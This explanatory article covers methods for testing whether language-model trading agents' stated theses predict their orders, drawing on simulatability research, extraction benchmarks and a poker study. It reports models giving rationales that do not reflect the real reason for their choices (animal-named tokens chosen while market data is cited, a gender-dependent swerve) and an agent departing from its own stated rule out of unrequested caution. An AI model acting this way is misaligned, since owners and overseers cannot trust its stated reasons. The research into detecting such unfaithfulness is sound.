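# Turning a trading agent's stated thesis into testable predictions about its orders

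## What does a trading agent write, and what does it send to the market?

A language-model trading agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind modern chatbots, to decide what to buy and sell in a financial market, and then places the trades itself. Automated trading is decades old, but conventional quantitative models typically produce a price forecast with no explicit chain of reasons, as *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), points out. Language-model agents usually write something down before they trade.

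A rationale is any text in which an agent gives reasons for a trade. It usually contains a thesis, which is a claim about what will happen in the market and why that makes the trade worthwhile. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of something. If the thesis is that bitcoin is about to rise, we would expect the agent to send an order to buy bitcoin, and we can check the order log to see whether it did.

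### One decision cycle

In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reproduces one trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from start to finish.

Every two or three minutes, a program sent the model a prompt describing the market and the model's account. At 10:10 New York time on 19 October, the prompt gave a bitcoin price of $107,982.50, a run of recent prices and some technical indicators. The account was worth $10,258.87, with $8,308.94 in available cash, and already held 5,164 units of another coin, XRP. The model first wrote out its reasoning. It checked that the XRP trade was still on plan, looked over the other coins and chose bitcoin. It proposed to put up 40% of its cash ($3,323) and borrow enough to control twenty times that sum,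 or about 0.62 bitcoin at the current price.

It then returned a few labelled fields with instructions to buy 0.62 bitcoin, sell at a loss if the price fell to $106,361, and take the profit at $111,000. In the justification field, it mentioned strong momentum and a move towards $110,000–111,000. The exchange filled the order at $108,026, $43.50 above the price in the prompt.

The fill gave the agent a new position, which is what it holds after its orders have gone through. Its exposure, the amount it gains or loses when a particular price moves, was now $62 for every $100 move in the price of bitcoin. Later prompts listed the position and its exit plan. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the model evaluated the position 443 times and held it each time. An automatic order closed the trade when bitcoin crossed $111,000.

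Other systems arrange the cycle differently, and some of the differences affect how to compare text with orders. In *LiveMACE* (2026), the agent must use software tools to fetch prices, account data and positions before it decides. It states the purpose of each request, so its reasons may be spread across many short notes. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), the model returns target portfolio weights that sum to 1, including cash, and the orders must be calculated from them. If an agent has a $10,000 portfolio with 20% in one stock and sets a target of 30%, it needs to buy $1,000 more of that stock.

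Software often checks a model's trades before they reach the market, too. *Prediction Arena* (2026), where agents trade contracts on the outcomes of real events, checks each trade against liquidity and concentration requirements before executing it. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar filter in DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event in which 3,505 agents traded their owners' real cryptocurrency. The filter rejected malformed or forbidden trades before they reached the market. Because the order a model writes can differ from the one the market receives, a good log records both.

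Most cycles produce no order. Each cycle in DX Terminal Pro had to end in a single decision to buy, sell or observe, and 7.5 million cycles led to roughly 300,000 actions on the blockchain, or about 4%.

### Orders and positions

An order needs a side (buy or sell), an instrument (the share, coin or contract), a quantity and a rule about price. A market order takes the best price available now, whereas a limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, so a limit order to buy at $50 will never fill at $51. A time limit fixes how long an unfilled order stays open, perhaps until the end of the day. The trader can cancel the order until it fills. Fills can be partial, so an agent that orders 10 shares may have a position of 6 while the order for the other 4 stays open.

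A sell order does not always mean a bet on falling prices. An agent that owns 10 shares and sells 4 still gains if the price goes up.

A few more terms come up constantly:

- A stop-loss closes a losing position at a preset price: a trader who buys at $50 with a stop-loss at $45 stands to lose about $5 a share.
- A profit target does the same on the winning side, for example by selling at $60 for a gain of $10.
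- Leverage lets a small deposit carry a larger position, so at 5× leverage $100 controls $500, and a 2% price move changes the deposit by 10%.
- Short selling means selling something borrowed and buying it back later: sell at $50, buy back at $40, and keep $10.
- A perpetual future is a contract with no expiry date that follows an asset's price, so that a long position in one bitcoin's worth gains $100 when bitcoin rises by $100, and a short position loses $100.

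The bitcoin trade above was a perpetual future at 20× leverage. At that leverage, a price fall of only about 3.75%, to $103,972, would have caused the exchange to liquidate the position, meaning to close it by force before the deposit ran out.

The agent also named an invalidation condition, which is an observable event, chosen in advance, that would make it give up the trade. Here the event was a fall below 40 in the four-hour RSI, a momentum gauge that runs from 0 to 100. The account data list order numbers for the stop-loss and the profit target, so both orders were already at the exchange and would trigger automatically. The RSI condition had no such order, so the agent had to notice the event and act on it. This makes the condition a much better test of whether the agent does what it wrote.

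### The texts around an order

The earliest text usually comes from the agent's owner. Owners in DX Terminal Pro wrote strategy instructions, each with a priority and an expiry date, and set five sliders for things like trade size and risk. Because a person wrote these instructions, they are not the agent's rationale, but they can still explain an order. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied a later fleet of agents trading on Hyperliquid and found that when owners named a level of leverage in their instructions, the agents' actual leverage followed it closely (a rank correlation of 0.836, where 1 is perfect agreement).

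A forward plan covers trades the agent has not yet made. The market experiment in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) requires one. In every round, each agent must update a private file called PLANS.txt with its intended strategy before it gives any price forecast or order.

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards a decision. *AI-Trader* (2025) records these traces in full. In its sample trace, which is typical, the model calls a company "a compelling buy" because it has beaten earnings expectations and its price-to-earnings ratio is low for its industry.

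The agent also writes a justification, a sentence or two attached to the order itself. In the output that Nof1 prints, the justification comes after the side, leverage and quantity. Language models write from beginning to end, so if the model wrote these fields in the printed order, it had already fixed the size of the trade when it started to justify it. The reasoning trace does not have this problem, at least in Nof1's example, where the margin and leverage appear in the trace before they appear in the order.

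Finally, an agent may write a report after the order, such as a daily summary for its owner. The plan, the trace and the justification all exist before the market receives the order, so later prices cannot have shaped them. But an agent that explains Monday's purchase in a report on Friday can mention Wednesday's rally. Timestamps are therefore important, because only text written before the order can supply a fair prediction of it. DX Terminal Pro kept a linked record for each cycle, from the owner's instructions through the prompt, the reasoning and the proposed trade to the final settlement.

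### Why anyone compares text with orders

An owner who cannot watch every trade may supervise an agent by reading its rationales, but this helps only if the rationales are a reliable guide to its orders. In the Hyperliquid fleet, a stated risk calculation was not a sign of safer trading. The fleet's designers tried requiring agents to calculate and state, before entering a trade, how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents did so in 45.0% of entry turns. Barton and colleagues found that the agents still chose the same sizes, and that those who stated the distance were liquidated more often than those who did not (5.8% against 1.2%).

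The other reason is legal, because whether an order is market abuse can depend on its purpose. Suppose an agent wants to buy 10 contracts cheaply. It posts an offer to sell 500, other traders see heavy supply and lower their prices, and the agent buys its 10 and cancels the offer to sell 500. An honest seller who changed their mind would leave the same cancelled order in the log.

This is spoofing. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited transactions* section, which covers futures and similar markets, defines it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution." Civil cases by the US futures regulator require some degree of intent beyond recklessness, according to *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding.

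European law looks first at an order's effect. The Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (European Union, 2014), remains in force in 2026. Its definition of market manipulation includes placing an order that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price (consolidated text, European Union, 2024). The regulation expressly covers algorithmic strategies and cancellations. Purpose is relevant as part of a defence, which requires a person to show legitimate reasons and conformity with an accepted market practice.

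Insider dealing also raises the question of a trader's reasons. Under the same regulation, a person commits it by using inside information to buy or sell the instruments it concerns, or to cancel or amend an earlier order. Inside information is precise, not public, and likely to move the price significantly if disclosed. An agent that finds an unannounced merger in a company's internal email would have inside information.

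The American test is stricter in one respect. Rule 10b5-1, in the eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, prohibits trading on such information in breach of a duty of trust or confidence, and a trade counts as "on the basis of" the information if the person was aware of it at the time. A rationale that cites only public price charts is therefore no excuse. The rule offers a defence to someone who, before learning the information, had adopted a written plan that fixed the amount, price and date of the trades, or that contained a formula or computer program for fixing them. The trades must follow the plan, and other conditions apply, including good faith and, for most people, a waiting period. Applying this defence involves comparing an earlier text with later orders, although the text has to be far more exact than most agents' rationales.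 It is less clear how much such a comparison could show about an agent's intent.

All of this requires records. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that EU law treats trading as algorithmic when a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, considers one parameter enough, even where humans intervene. An agent that picks its own quantities would seem to qualify. ESMA (2026) published the non-binding briefing in February and included a section on the use of AI.

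The binding duties are narrower. The chapter *High-Frequency Algorithmic Trading Technique and Final Provisions* of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires high-frequency firms to record the details of every order immediately after submission and keep them for five years. An agent that decides every few minutes is probably too slow to count as high-frequency. The European Union's *Record-keeping of orders* (2025) requires crypto-asset service providers to record every initial client order and every initial decision to deal. Both provisions cover the details of orders, not the reasons for them, so an agent's reasoning may well survive only where its operator chose to store it.

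### Profit, consistency and faithfulness

Whether a trade like Nof1's made money, whether the agent's reasoning was good, and whether the agent followed that reasoning are three separate questions. Knowing that the trade made money does not answer the other two.

Was the trade profitable? If the exit filled at the target price, it made about $1,840 before fees.

An agent is consistent if its orders match what it wrote, and here they broadly did. The agent wrote that bitcoin would rise to around $111,000, bought bitcoin, and held it until the price got there. Consistency doesn't depend on profit. If bitcoin had dropped to the stop-loss instead, the agent would have lost about $1,030 and been just as consistent. An agent that predicts a fall but buys anyway is inconsistent, even if the price rises and it makes a profit.

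Faithfulness, meaning whether the text gives the real reason for the order, is much harder to establish. Barton and colleagues' MEMEbench test reconstructed live trading scenarios and swapped the tokens' names while tracking the market statistics, over 18,560 model calls and 383 names. Models picked tokens with animal names more often than others, even when their explanations cited market data. An agent might write that a token's trading volume is surging and buy it, when it would have passed over the same figures under a duller name. Comparing its text with its order would not reveal this.

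## When does a sentence about a trade count as a prediction?

A sentence about a trade counts as a prediction if it rules out orders that the agent might otherwise have sent. Suppose an agent with a $50,000 account is considering a $50 share and writes on Monday morning, "buy about 2% of the account today, sell after Thursday's earnings". Two percent of the account is $1,000, or 20 shares. If "about" allows 25% either way, the agent should buy between 15 and 25 shares on Monday and keep them until the company has reported its results. An order for 200 shares, a short sale, or a sale on Wednesday would contradict the text.

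Suppose the agent writes "the outlook is constructive." In market commentary, "constructive" means mildly optimistic, so a short sale would be odd. But very few order logs would contradict the sentence, because it fits buying 5 shares or 500, today or next month, and it also fits doing nothing.

The admissible set is all the orders that a given rationale allows. We need the market and account data as well as the text to work it out, because the same words allow different orders in different circumstances. If the share cost $100, the Monday sentence would allow 8 to 12 shares. If the agent had only $300 in cash and could not borrow, it could not send any order that fit the sentence.

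A statement that an agent will not trade can also be a prediction. If the agent writes "no trades until Thursday's earnings", any trade before then would make the statement false.

How informative such a sentence is depends on what orders we would expect from the agent without knowing its rationale (the baseline). In DX Terminal Pro, a program that always guessed "no trade" would have been right in about 96% of cycles. An agent there that wrote "I will wait" and then waited therefore told its owner very little, and much less than one that wrote "I will buy now" and then bought.

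### Conditions for a fair test

A test is fair only if the text has a timestamp from before the order, whoever derives the prediction has not seen the order, and the tester fixes the baseline in advance.

The timestamp is hard to get right because an agent may produce its reasoning and its orders in one response. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, the agents write their plans files before their orders, which helps, but they also revise the files every round, so a tester would need a saved copy of each version.

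The reader must not see the order, because hindsight makes vague text look precise. Someone who knows that the agent bought 500 shares will easily read "constructive" as "buy". Language models that act as readers have a similar weakness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes anchoring as a common failure of such judges. When a judge has to predict a model's answer to a follow-up question, it may repeat the model's answer to the original question.

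Suppose purchases make up 50% of an agent's trades over the year but 90% in a month when prices rise. A correct "buy" prediction for that month looks good against the yearly baseline but nearly worthless against the monthly one. A tester who chooses the baseline after seeing the results can get whichever answer they like.

### Counterfactual simulatability

The main method for testing explanations as predictions comes from research on question answering. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) measure what they call counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a question, a model's answer and its explanation, then infers how the model would answer a related question, the counterfactual. If a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", the reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too, even though they can't.

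An explanation can therefore do well on this test while describing a terrible rule. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". Anyone who knows this policy can predict the refusals, even though the policy is poor. Similarly, "I buy coins with animal names" would let a reader accurately predict the orders of an agent that really did so, even though it is a bad reason to trade.

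The reader may also answer "cannot tell". Chen and colleagues told their readers to infer an answer only if the explanation, together with common knowledge, implied one. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will say yes when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks, while "Omnivores can eat meat" doesn't imply an answer to that question. On a set of yes/no questions requiring multi-step reasoning, the readers could infer an answer to about 59% of the follow-up questions.

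Two measures then describe an explanation:

- Precision is the share of inferable cases in which the reader's inference matches what the model actually does.
- Generality is the variety of those cases, calculated as one minus the average similarity between pairs of them.

Precision on the yes/no questions averaged about 80%. It fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model justify an answer it had not chosen, which suggests that the measure can pick out bad explanations. But people's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Someone who supervises a trading agent by checking whether its rationales sound sensible may therefore miss the bad ones.

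Both measures apply to trading. Precision is the share of testable situations in which the agent's order falls inside the admissible set. Generality is the variety of market situations for which the rationale defines an admissible set. "I buy companies that beat their earnings forecasts and sell those that miss" is general because it applies to any listed company in any quarter, while "I am buying this share on Tuesday's merger rumour" applies to almost no other situation.

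To calculate generality, we could describe each situation by four features, such as the instrument, the trend, the volatility and whether the agent already has a position. If we compare three situations in pairs, and the pairs share three, two and one of the four features, the average similarity is 0.5 and the generality is also 0.5. Chen and colleagues found that general explanations were neither more nor less precise than narrow ones, so a trading rule's generality is no reason to trust it more.

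Unlike a yes-or-no answer, an order has a side, a size, a price and a time. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to open-ended outputs by letting the reader infer a set of possible outputs. The inference is correct if the model's actual output is in the set, which is how an admissible set works.

Limpijankit and colleagues could not list every possible output, so they split each explanation into small claims and checked how many held for the new output. GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of how it summarised news had a precision of 0.81 when it reasoned before answering and 0.89 when it explained afterwards. The figures for medical suggestions were 0.51 and 0.59. The researchers suggest that the method suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones, because a model can summarise every article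 in much the same way, while medical advice depends on the details of the case. Trading looks closer to the medical task, since one line of news can rightly change an order.

However, some of the gap may come from the splitting. GPT-4 Turbo split the news explanations correctly 96% of the time and the medical ones only 57% of the time. But precision rose to 1.00 when the model could see the original explanation while answering the new case, which suggests that the procedure does detect when a model follows its explanation.

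Precision has one obvious loophole, which is that a vague enough rationale allows every order and is never wrong.

### How much does the explanation add?

A precision of 80% is less impressive if the reader would have scored 75% without the explanation. This is a serious concern in trading, because a predictor that sees the same prices as the agent may guess many of the agent's orders without the explanation.

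Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models can guess many of a classifier's outputs without an explanation of its behavior. They asked the models to predict the outputs of text classifiers on test cases chosen so that the classifier was wrong half the time. Some predictors were given only a task description and the category names, yet they scored above 70% on several datasets. Always giving the correct label would have scored 50%, so these predictors must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations changed the scores only slightly.

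When the category names were hidden, the best-scoring "explanation" was one that merely revealed them. A trading test that replaced tickers with codes would have the same weakness if the rationale mentioned "the maker of the iPhone".

The natural remedy is to have the same predictor guess twice, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* for 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its judgement. Five other models then predicted its judgement on a similar case. In most of the datasets, the similar case was a real record that differed from the original in at most two features. The predictors saw the original case and judgement both times, so only the explanation differed.

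For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%. Mayne and colleagues divide this gain by the largest gain possible:

(0.8205 − 0.725) / (1 − 0.725) ≈ 0.347

In other words, the explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. Across the 18 models the figure ran from 11% to 37%.

All five predictors were wrong after reading between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when it could have swerved into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. An agent that writes "I never trade against the trend" and then trades against it in one particular coin would mislead its owner in the same way.

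The study also gives a good reason to fix the baseline early. Of the six Qwen models, the smallest gained the least from its explanations when compared with predictors who already knew its original judgement, but the most when compared with predictors who knew only the new case. It gave the same judgement almost every time, so the predictors learned a great deal from seeing one.

Other 2026 experiments found gains from tiny to large:

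- Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, kept only follow-up questions on which the predictor and the model disagreed about the correct answer. On two datasets, seeing the model's reasoning added about 1.5 percentage points. Training the model to write more predictive reasoning raised this to 2.4 points on one and 3 on the other.
- In the user study by Hong and Roth, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.
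- Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passages, with a language model as the predictor. Step-by-step reasoning added 18 to 24 points, and explanations written after the answer added about 3 to 4.

The user study is the most worrying result for an owner who reads rationales, because its readers became much more confident but hardly more accurate. The study was small and covered general knowledge, so the exact figures may not apply to trading.

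The large gains also need careful interpretation, because most of the help seems to have come from what the reasoning revealed about the passage. In the passage experiment, one model's step-by-step reasoning added 24.0 points when the judge predicted that model, and still added 18.2 on average when the judge predicted a different one. Mayne and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they replaced the GPT-5 family's explanations with ones from outside models that had given the same answer, the share of errors removed fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%.

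A trading rationale may likewise help mainly because it summarizes the market competently. A tester could check this by adding a third guess, made after the predictor reads a different agent's rationale for the same trade. Only the gain from the agent's own rationale over that guess would reflect something particular to the agent. None of these experiments used trading agents, so we don't yet know how large that gain would be.

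### The order at hand and later orders

We can compare a rationale with the order it accompanies, or with the later orders that the same thesis implies once prices have changed. The first comparison catches plain mismatches, such as an agent that writes 2% and orders 20%. But a rationale often contains the order. In Nof1's bitcoin trade, the model chose the margin and leverage in its reasoning trace, so a match mostly shows that it copied its own numbers correctly. Chen and colleagues gave this kind of leak, where the explanation contains the answer, as a reason to test explanations on new inputs.

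Later orders are a harder test. Under the bitcoin agent's invalidation condition, a four-hour RSI below 40, it can hold at an RSI of 45 but must sell at 38. Its repeated decisions to hold are consistent with that condition as long as the RSI stayed above 40, but an agent that never closed a trade early would have made the same decisions. The orders can distinguish the two only when the RSI drops below 40.

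One option is to wait for the event to happen in the market. The conditions are then real, but the event may never happen, and other news may arrive first and give the agent good reason to write a new thesis. The other option is to replay the decision by saving the prompt, changing an input and running the model again.

Replays of this kind are practical. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reran five trading agents built on GPT-4o at 30 moments for each of ten stocks, after altering the news, the price history and the indicators. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were reciting remembered market history, which is plausible because the test period fell before the model's training data ended. But they did not compare the results with the agents' rationales, and an unchanged prediction is sometimes consistent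 with the rationale. For example, an agent that buys because profits are rising has no reason to change its prediction when someone edits the RSI. The same experiment would test consistency if the rationale were used to determine which edits should change the order.

One replay is not enough, because language models do not always give the same answer twice. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. One model kept misstating the range of a small computer function, and the proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled it. Renaming the parameters reduced the error from 26 responses in 30 to 1 in 30. The paper counted an edit as changing behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving behaviour unchanged if it moved the rate by 15 or less. By that standard,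 a bitcoin agent that sold in 2 of 30 replays at an RSI of 45, and in 27 of 30 at an RSI of 38, would have described its exit rule accurately.

The altered market also has to be possible. The RSI is calculated from recent prices, so a prompt can't change it to 38 and leave the price history unchanged. Mayne and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by taking their new cases from real data. A trading test could do the same with real periods in which the RSI fell, preferably from after the model's training data ended. These periods should closely resemble the original. The explanations helped less when Mayne and colleagues allowed more features to differ between the two cases, and a thesis about bitcoin at $108,000 is probably a poor guide to what the agent would do at $60,000.

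## How is the thesis extracted from the text, and how much error does that add?

Extraction turns an agent's free text into fields that a program can compare with the agent's orders. It is easy to get wrong, and an extractor that misreads one rationale in four will make a consistent agent look unreliable.

### Counting words and matching phrases

The crudest method is to count words. A program subtracts the number of sell-related words in a rationale from the number of buy-related words and takes the sign of the result as the direction. *Dissecting AI Trading* measured its agents' stated intentions this way. The method takes little compute, and anyone can repeat it exactly. But "I won't buy until the selling stops" contains one buy word and one sell word, so it scores zero even though it rules out a purchase for now.

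Sentiment scores, which rate a text from negative to positive, have a similar weakness. *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks* (2026) points out that simple measures of this kind do not represent trading intent or sarcasm. For example, an agent can admire a company but refuse to buy its shares at today's price.

A phrase-matching program searches the text for expressions that state a conclusion, such as "should buy" or "best to wait", and keeps the last one, since writers often put their conclusion at the end. Suppose an agent writes, "I should buy here. With earnings tomorrow it might be best to wait, but the price already reflects that risk." The program keeps "best to wait", so when the agent buys, as it said it would, the program wrongly reports a mismatch.

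### Filling in a schema

A second language model can read the whole rationale and fill in a fixed form, called a schema. Suppose an agent writes:

"Copper is up 12% since August, but Northfield Copper's shares have barely moved. I expect them to catch up before the company reports on 12 November, so I will buy over the next two sessions. If copper closes below $9,400 a tonne, the idea no longer holds."

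| Field | Value | Supporting words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction | Buy | "I will buy" |
| Instrument | Northfield Copper shares | "Northfield Copper's shares" |
| Size | Not stated | None |
| Entry window | Next two trading sessions | "over the next two sessions" |
| Horizon | Until the report on 12 November | "before the company reports" |
| Invalidation condition | Copper closes below $9,400 a tonne | "the idea is dead" |

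The form needs to allow "not stated" as an answer. If the thesis gives no order size and the model fills in a typical 5% of the account, it invents a prediction, and an order for 2% would then count as a mismatch. The opposite mistake is to leave a stated invalidation condition blank, so that the test wouldn't expect the agent to sell if copper closed at $9,300. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for structured extraction, calls the first error a hallucination and the second an omission. A trading test should score blanks as a different benchmark, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), does, by giving credit for a correct blank and penalizing an invented value as heavily as a wrong one.

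The column of supporting words lets a person check each answer. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, used this design on 41,640 analyst reports about US companies. A language model answered ten questions about each report on a scale from −3 to +3 and gave a short quotation or paraphrase to support each answer. In their example report, on Nvidia, the model gave +3 when asked whether the analyst expected the next earnings to beat the market's forecasts. But the supporting sentence is only about past earnings that beat forecasts. The analyst may well have expected another beat, but the sentence is not evidence of it, and nobody could have spotted the problem from the score alone.

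Kim and Lim also told the model to answer 0 only if the report expressed a neutral view, and to leave the answer blank if it expressed no view. About 65% of the reports did not discuss dividends and share buybacks, so treating silence as a view would have recorded thousands of opinions that the reports never expressed. Kim and Lim later replaced the blanks with zeros for their statistical forecasts, which made little difference. Doing so in a consistency test would be a mistake, because a blank means there is nothing to test.

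The schema was better than the cruder methods at identifying whether an analyst had raised or cut a target price (the price the analyst thinks a share should reach). Before the test, Kim and Lim hid the target prices and the words announcing any change. They measured success by AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen raise scores higher than a randomly chosen cut, so guessing gives 0.5. The schema scored 0.859, compared with 0.740 for a financial word list and 0.773 for FinBERT, a language model trained to detect financial sentiment.

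The schema was weaker at detecting whether the analyst had changed the target at all. It scored 0.718 at distinguishing raised targets from unchanged ones, and 0.734 at distinguishing cut targets from unchanged ones. An embedding, which represents the whole text as a long list of numbers, scored 0.876 and 0.890 on the same reports, so the information was in the text and the ten answers had lost much of it. A trading schema could fail in the same way if it recorded whether an agent is bullish or bearish but not whether it intends to act today.

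*VideoConviction* (Galarnyk, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could recover the stock recommendations that five experts had labelled in 288 YouTube videos. When DeepSeek-V3 read only the relevant part of each transcript, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false answers, was 77.6 out of 100 for naming the stock, 51.4 for getting both the stock and the action right, and 28.2 when it also had to judge the speaker's conviction. The models often mistook general commentary for a recommendation to buy or sell.

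Those models are old, and people talking on YouTube are probably harder to interpret than a trading agent. Newer models read trading rules well. *MintEval* (Wang, Wang and He, 2026) had a language model rewrite 800 trading programs as messages in traders' slang, then asked four other models to identify the rules from a menu. Three of the four filled in about 94% of the fields correctly.

But small errors add up across a form. If a model gets each of six fields right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, about one rationale in four will have at least one wrong field (0.95⁶ ≈ 74% will have none).

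### Asking the agent to declare its conclusion

The strictest method is to make the agent fill in the form itself before it trades. The prompt in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026) requires a signal, quantity, stop-loss, profit target, invalidation condition, justification, confidence level and amount at risk in dollars. The trading software does not enforce the amount at risk or place the stop-loss at the exchange, so the agent can break both commitments, which makes them worth testing.

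Other forms are less useful. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), each entry contains a stock, a side, a confidence level, a short reason and either a number of shares or a target weight. Most of these fields specify the order itself, so comparing them with what reached the market would test the software rather than the agent. Any thesis would still be in the free-text reason.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed form for the thesis. Its agents write numbered claims, each with its evidence, assumptions, confidence level and "falsifiers", meaning evidence that would count against the claim. Every position must list the claims that support it, so if a claim later fails, a tester knows which positions the agent should reconsider.

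A stricter form may also change how the agent trades. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, agents with the most demanding prompts kept 17.0% of their money in cash, versus 7.5% with a looser version. The demanding prompts asked for more detailed reasoning as well as a stricter format, so we can't tell how much the format contributed. Either way, an agent's score with a detailed form may not apply to the same agent without one.

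Agents also sometimes return output in the wrong format. In a four-week trial in *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026), the model minimax-m3 sometimes returned an empty value where the software required a list. The software rejected the decision and left the portfolio unchanged, and the model held on 8 of 18 trading days. If its rationale on one of those days had called for a purchase, the log would have looked like an agent ignoring its own advice. The holds stopped after Qu and Chen changed how the software handled bad output.

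### The poker study

The best measurement of how much the extraction method matters comes from poker. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em and split each decision into two steps. The first, from reasoning to conclusion, concerns whether the decision the agent announces follows from its own analysis. The second, from conclusion to action, concerns whether the agent makes the move it announced.

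Wang ran 200 hands with each of three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner. To measure the second step, Wang compared two ways of finding the announced decision. One used a phrase parser of the kind described above, which looked for expressions such as "should raise". The other read an explicit tag, a line where the agent had to write "DECISION" followed by fold, check, call or raise.

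| Model | Mismatches, phrase parser | Responses it could read | Mismatches, decision tag | Responses with a readable tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Not meaningful | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

Haiku seemed to act against its own decision about a quarter of the time with the phrase parser, but less than 1% of the time with the tag. The parser made errors because the agents mentioned several possible moves while thinking, and the last one was often not the one they chose.

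Flash-Lite gives the cleaner comparison because its two figures are consistent with a single run, and they still differ by a factor of twelve. Haiku's figure for the tag probably comes from a larger run with a different prompt, since its confidence interval (0.4% to 1.2%) is too narrow for the 387 decisions in Haiku's ordinary step-by-step run.

Extraction failed in another way for DeepSeek-Reasoner, which returns its reasoning in a separate field, so the phrase parser found text to read in only three answers. The tag was also missing from 38% of its responses, partly because the model sometimes ended its turn before writing the labelled lines. The 1.4% rate therefore covers only the responses that had a tag, and the rate could be higher in the others.

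Wang made the agents write out, on four labelled lines, their equity (roughly, the share of the pot that the hand should win on average), the pot odds (the cost of calling divided by the size of the pot after the call), the rule and the decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. Wang also estimated the true equity from 500 simulated deals and used it to work out a reference move.

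Haiku produced 1,928 complete responses in 150 hands and chose the reference move 62.1% of the time. Wang could classify 653 of its 731 errors:

- In 37.8%, the agent had bad inputs: its stated equity was more than 0.15 away from the simulated value.
- In 33.4%, it misapplied the rule: the inputs were reasonable, but the decision did not follow from them.
- The other 28.8% were borderline cases, close to a threshold.

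In one misapplication, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule it had just written down required a raise, since 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217. Haiku called instead, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength".

Of the 218 misapplications, 99.5% were too cautious, with the agent calling, checking or folding when its rule required a raise. If Haiku simply could not compare two numbers, we would expect more mistakes in the other direction. Some of the imbalance may come from the rule, though. When there is nothing to call, the pot odds are zero, so the rule requires a raise with almost any hand. The agent therefore has many more chances to be too cautious than too bold.

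Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and not to add caveats about the quality of its hand. This cut misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8% and raised agreement with the reference move from 60.6% to 68.8%, so the caution was partly a default that an instruction could change. DeepSeek-Reasoner showed much less of this caution. Misapplied rules accounted for only 8.4% of its classifiable errors, and bad inputs for 51.5%.

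A trading agent might likewise write that it buys whenever it expects a gain of more than 2%, estimate a gain of 5%, and then declare "hold" and place no order. A test that compared only the declared decision with the agent's orders would find them consistent, even though the agent broke its own rule. To catch this, the form also has to record the rule and the expected gain.

### Why extraction error swamps the signal

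Suppose an agent can only buy or sell. Let *m* be the true share of orders that contradict the rationale, and *e* the share of rationales that the parser misreads. With two options, every misreading reverses the result, so a match looks like a mismatch and a mismatch looks like a match. If misreadings are equally likely in both cases, then:

observed mismatch rate = *m*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *m*)*e*

For an agent with a true mismatch rate of 1% and a parser that is wrong 25% of the time:

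0.01 × 0.75 + 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.0075 + 0.2475 = 0.255

The observed mismatch rate is 25.5%. In 1,000 orders, the parser would flag about 255, but only seven or eight of those would be real mismatches. If the true mismatch rate rose tenfold to 10%, the observed rate would rise only to 30%. The formula is only a rough guide for poker, which has more than two moves, but 25.5% is close to the rate from Wang's phrase parser.

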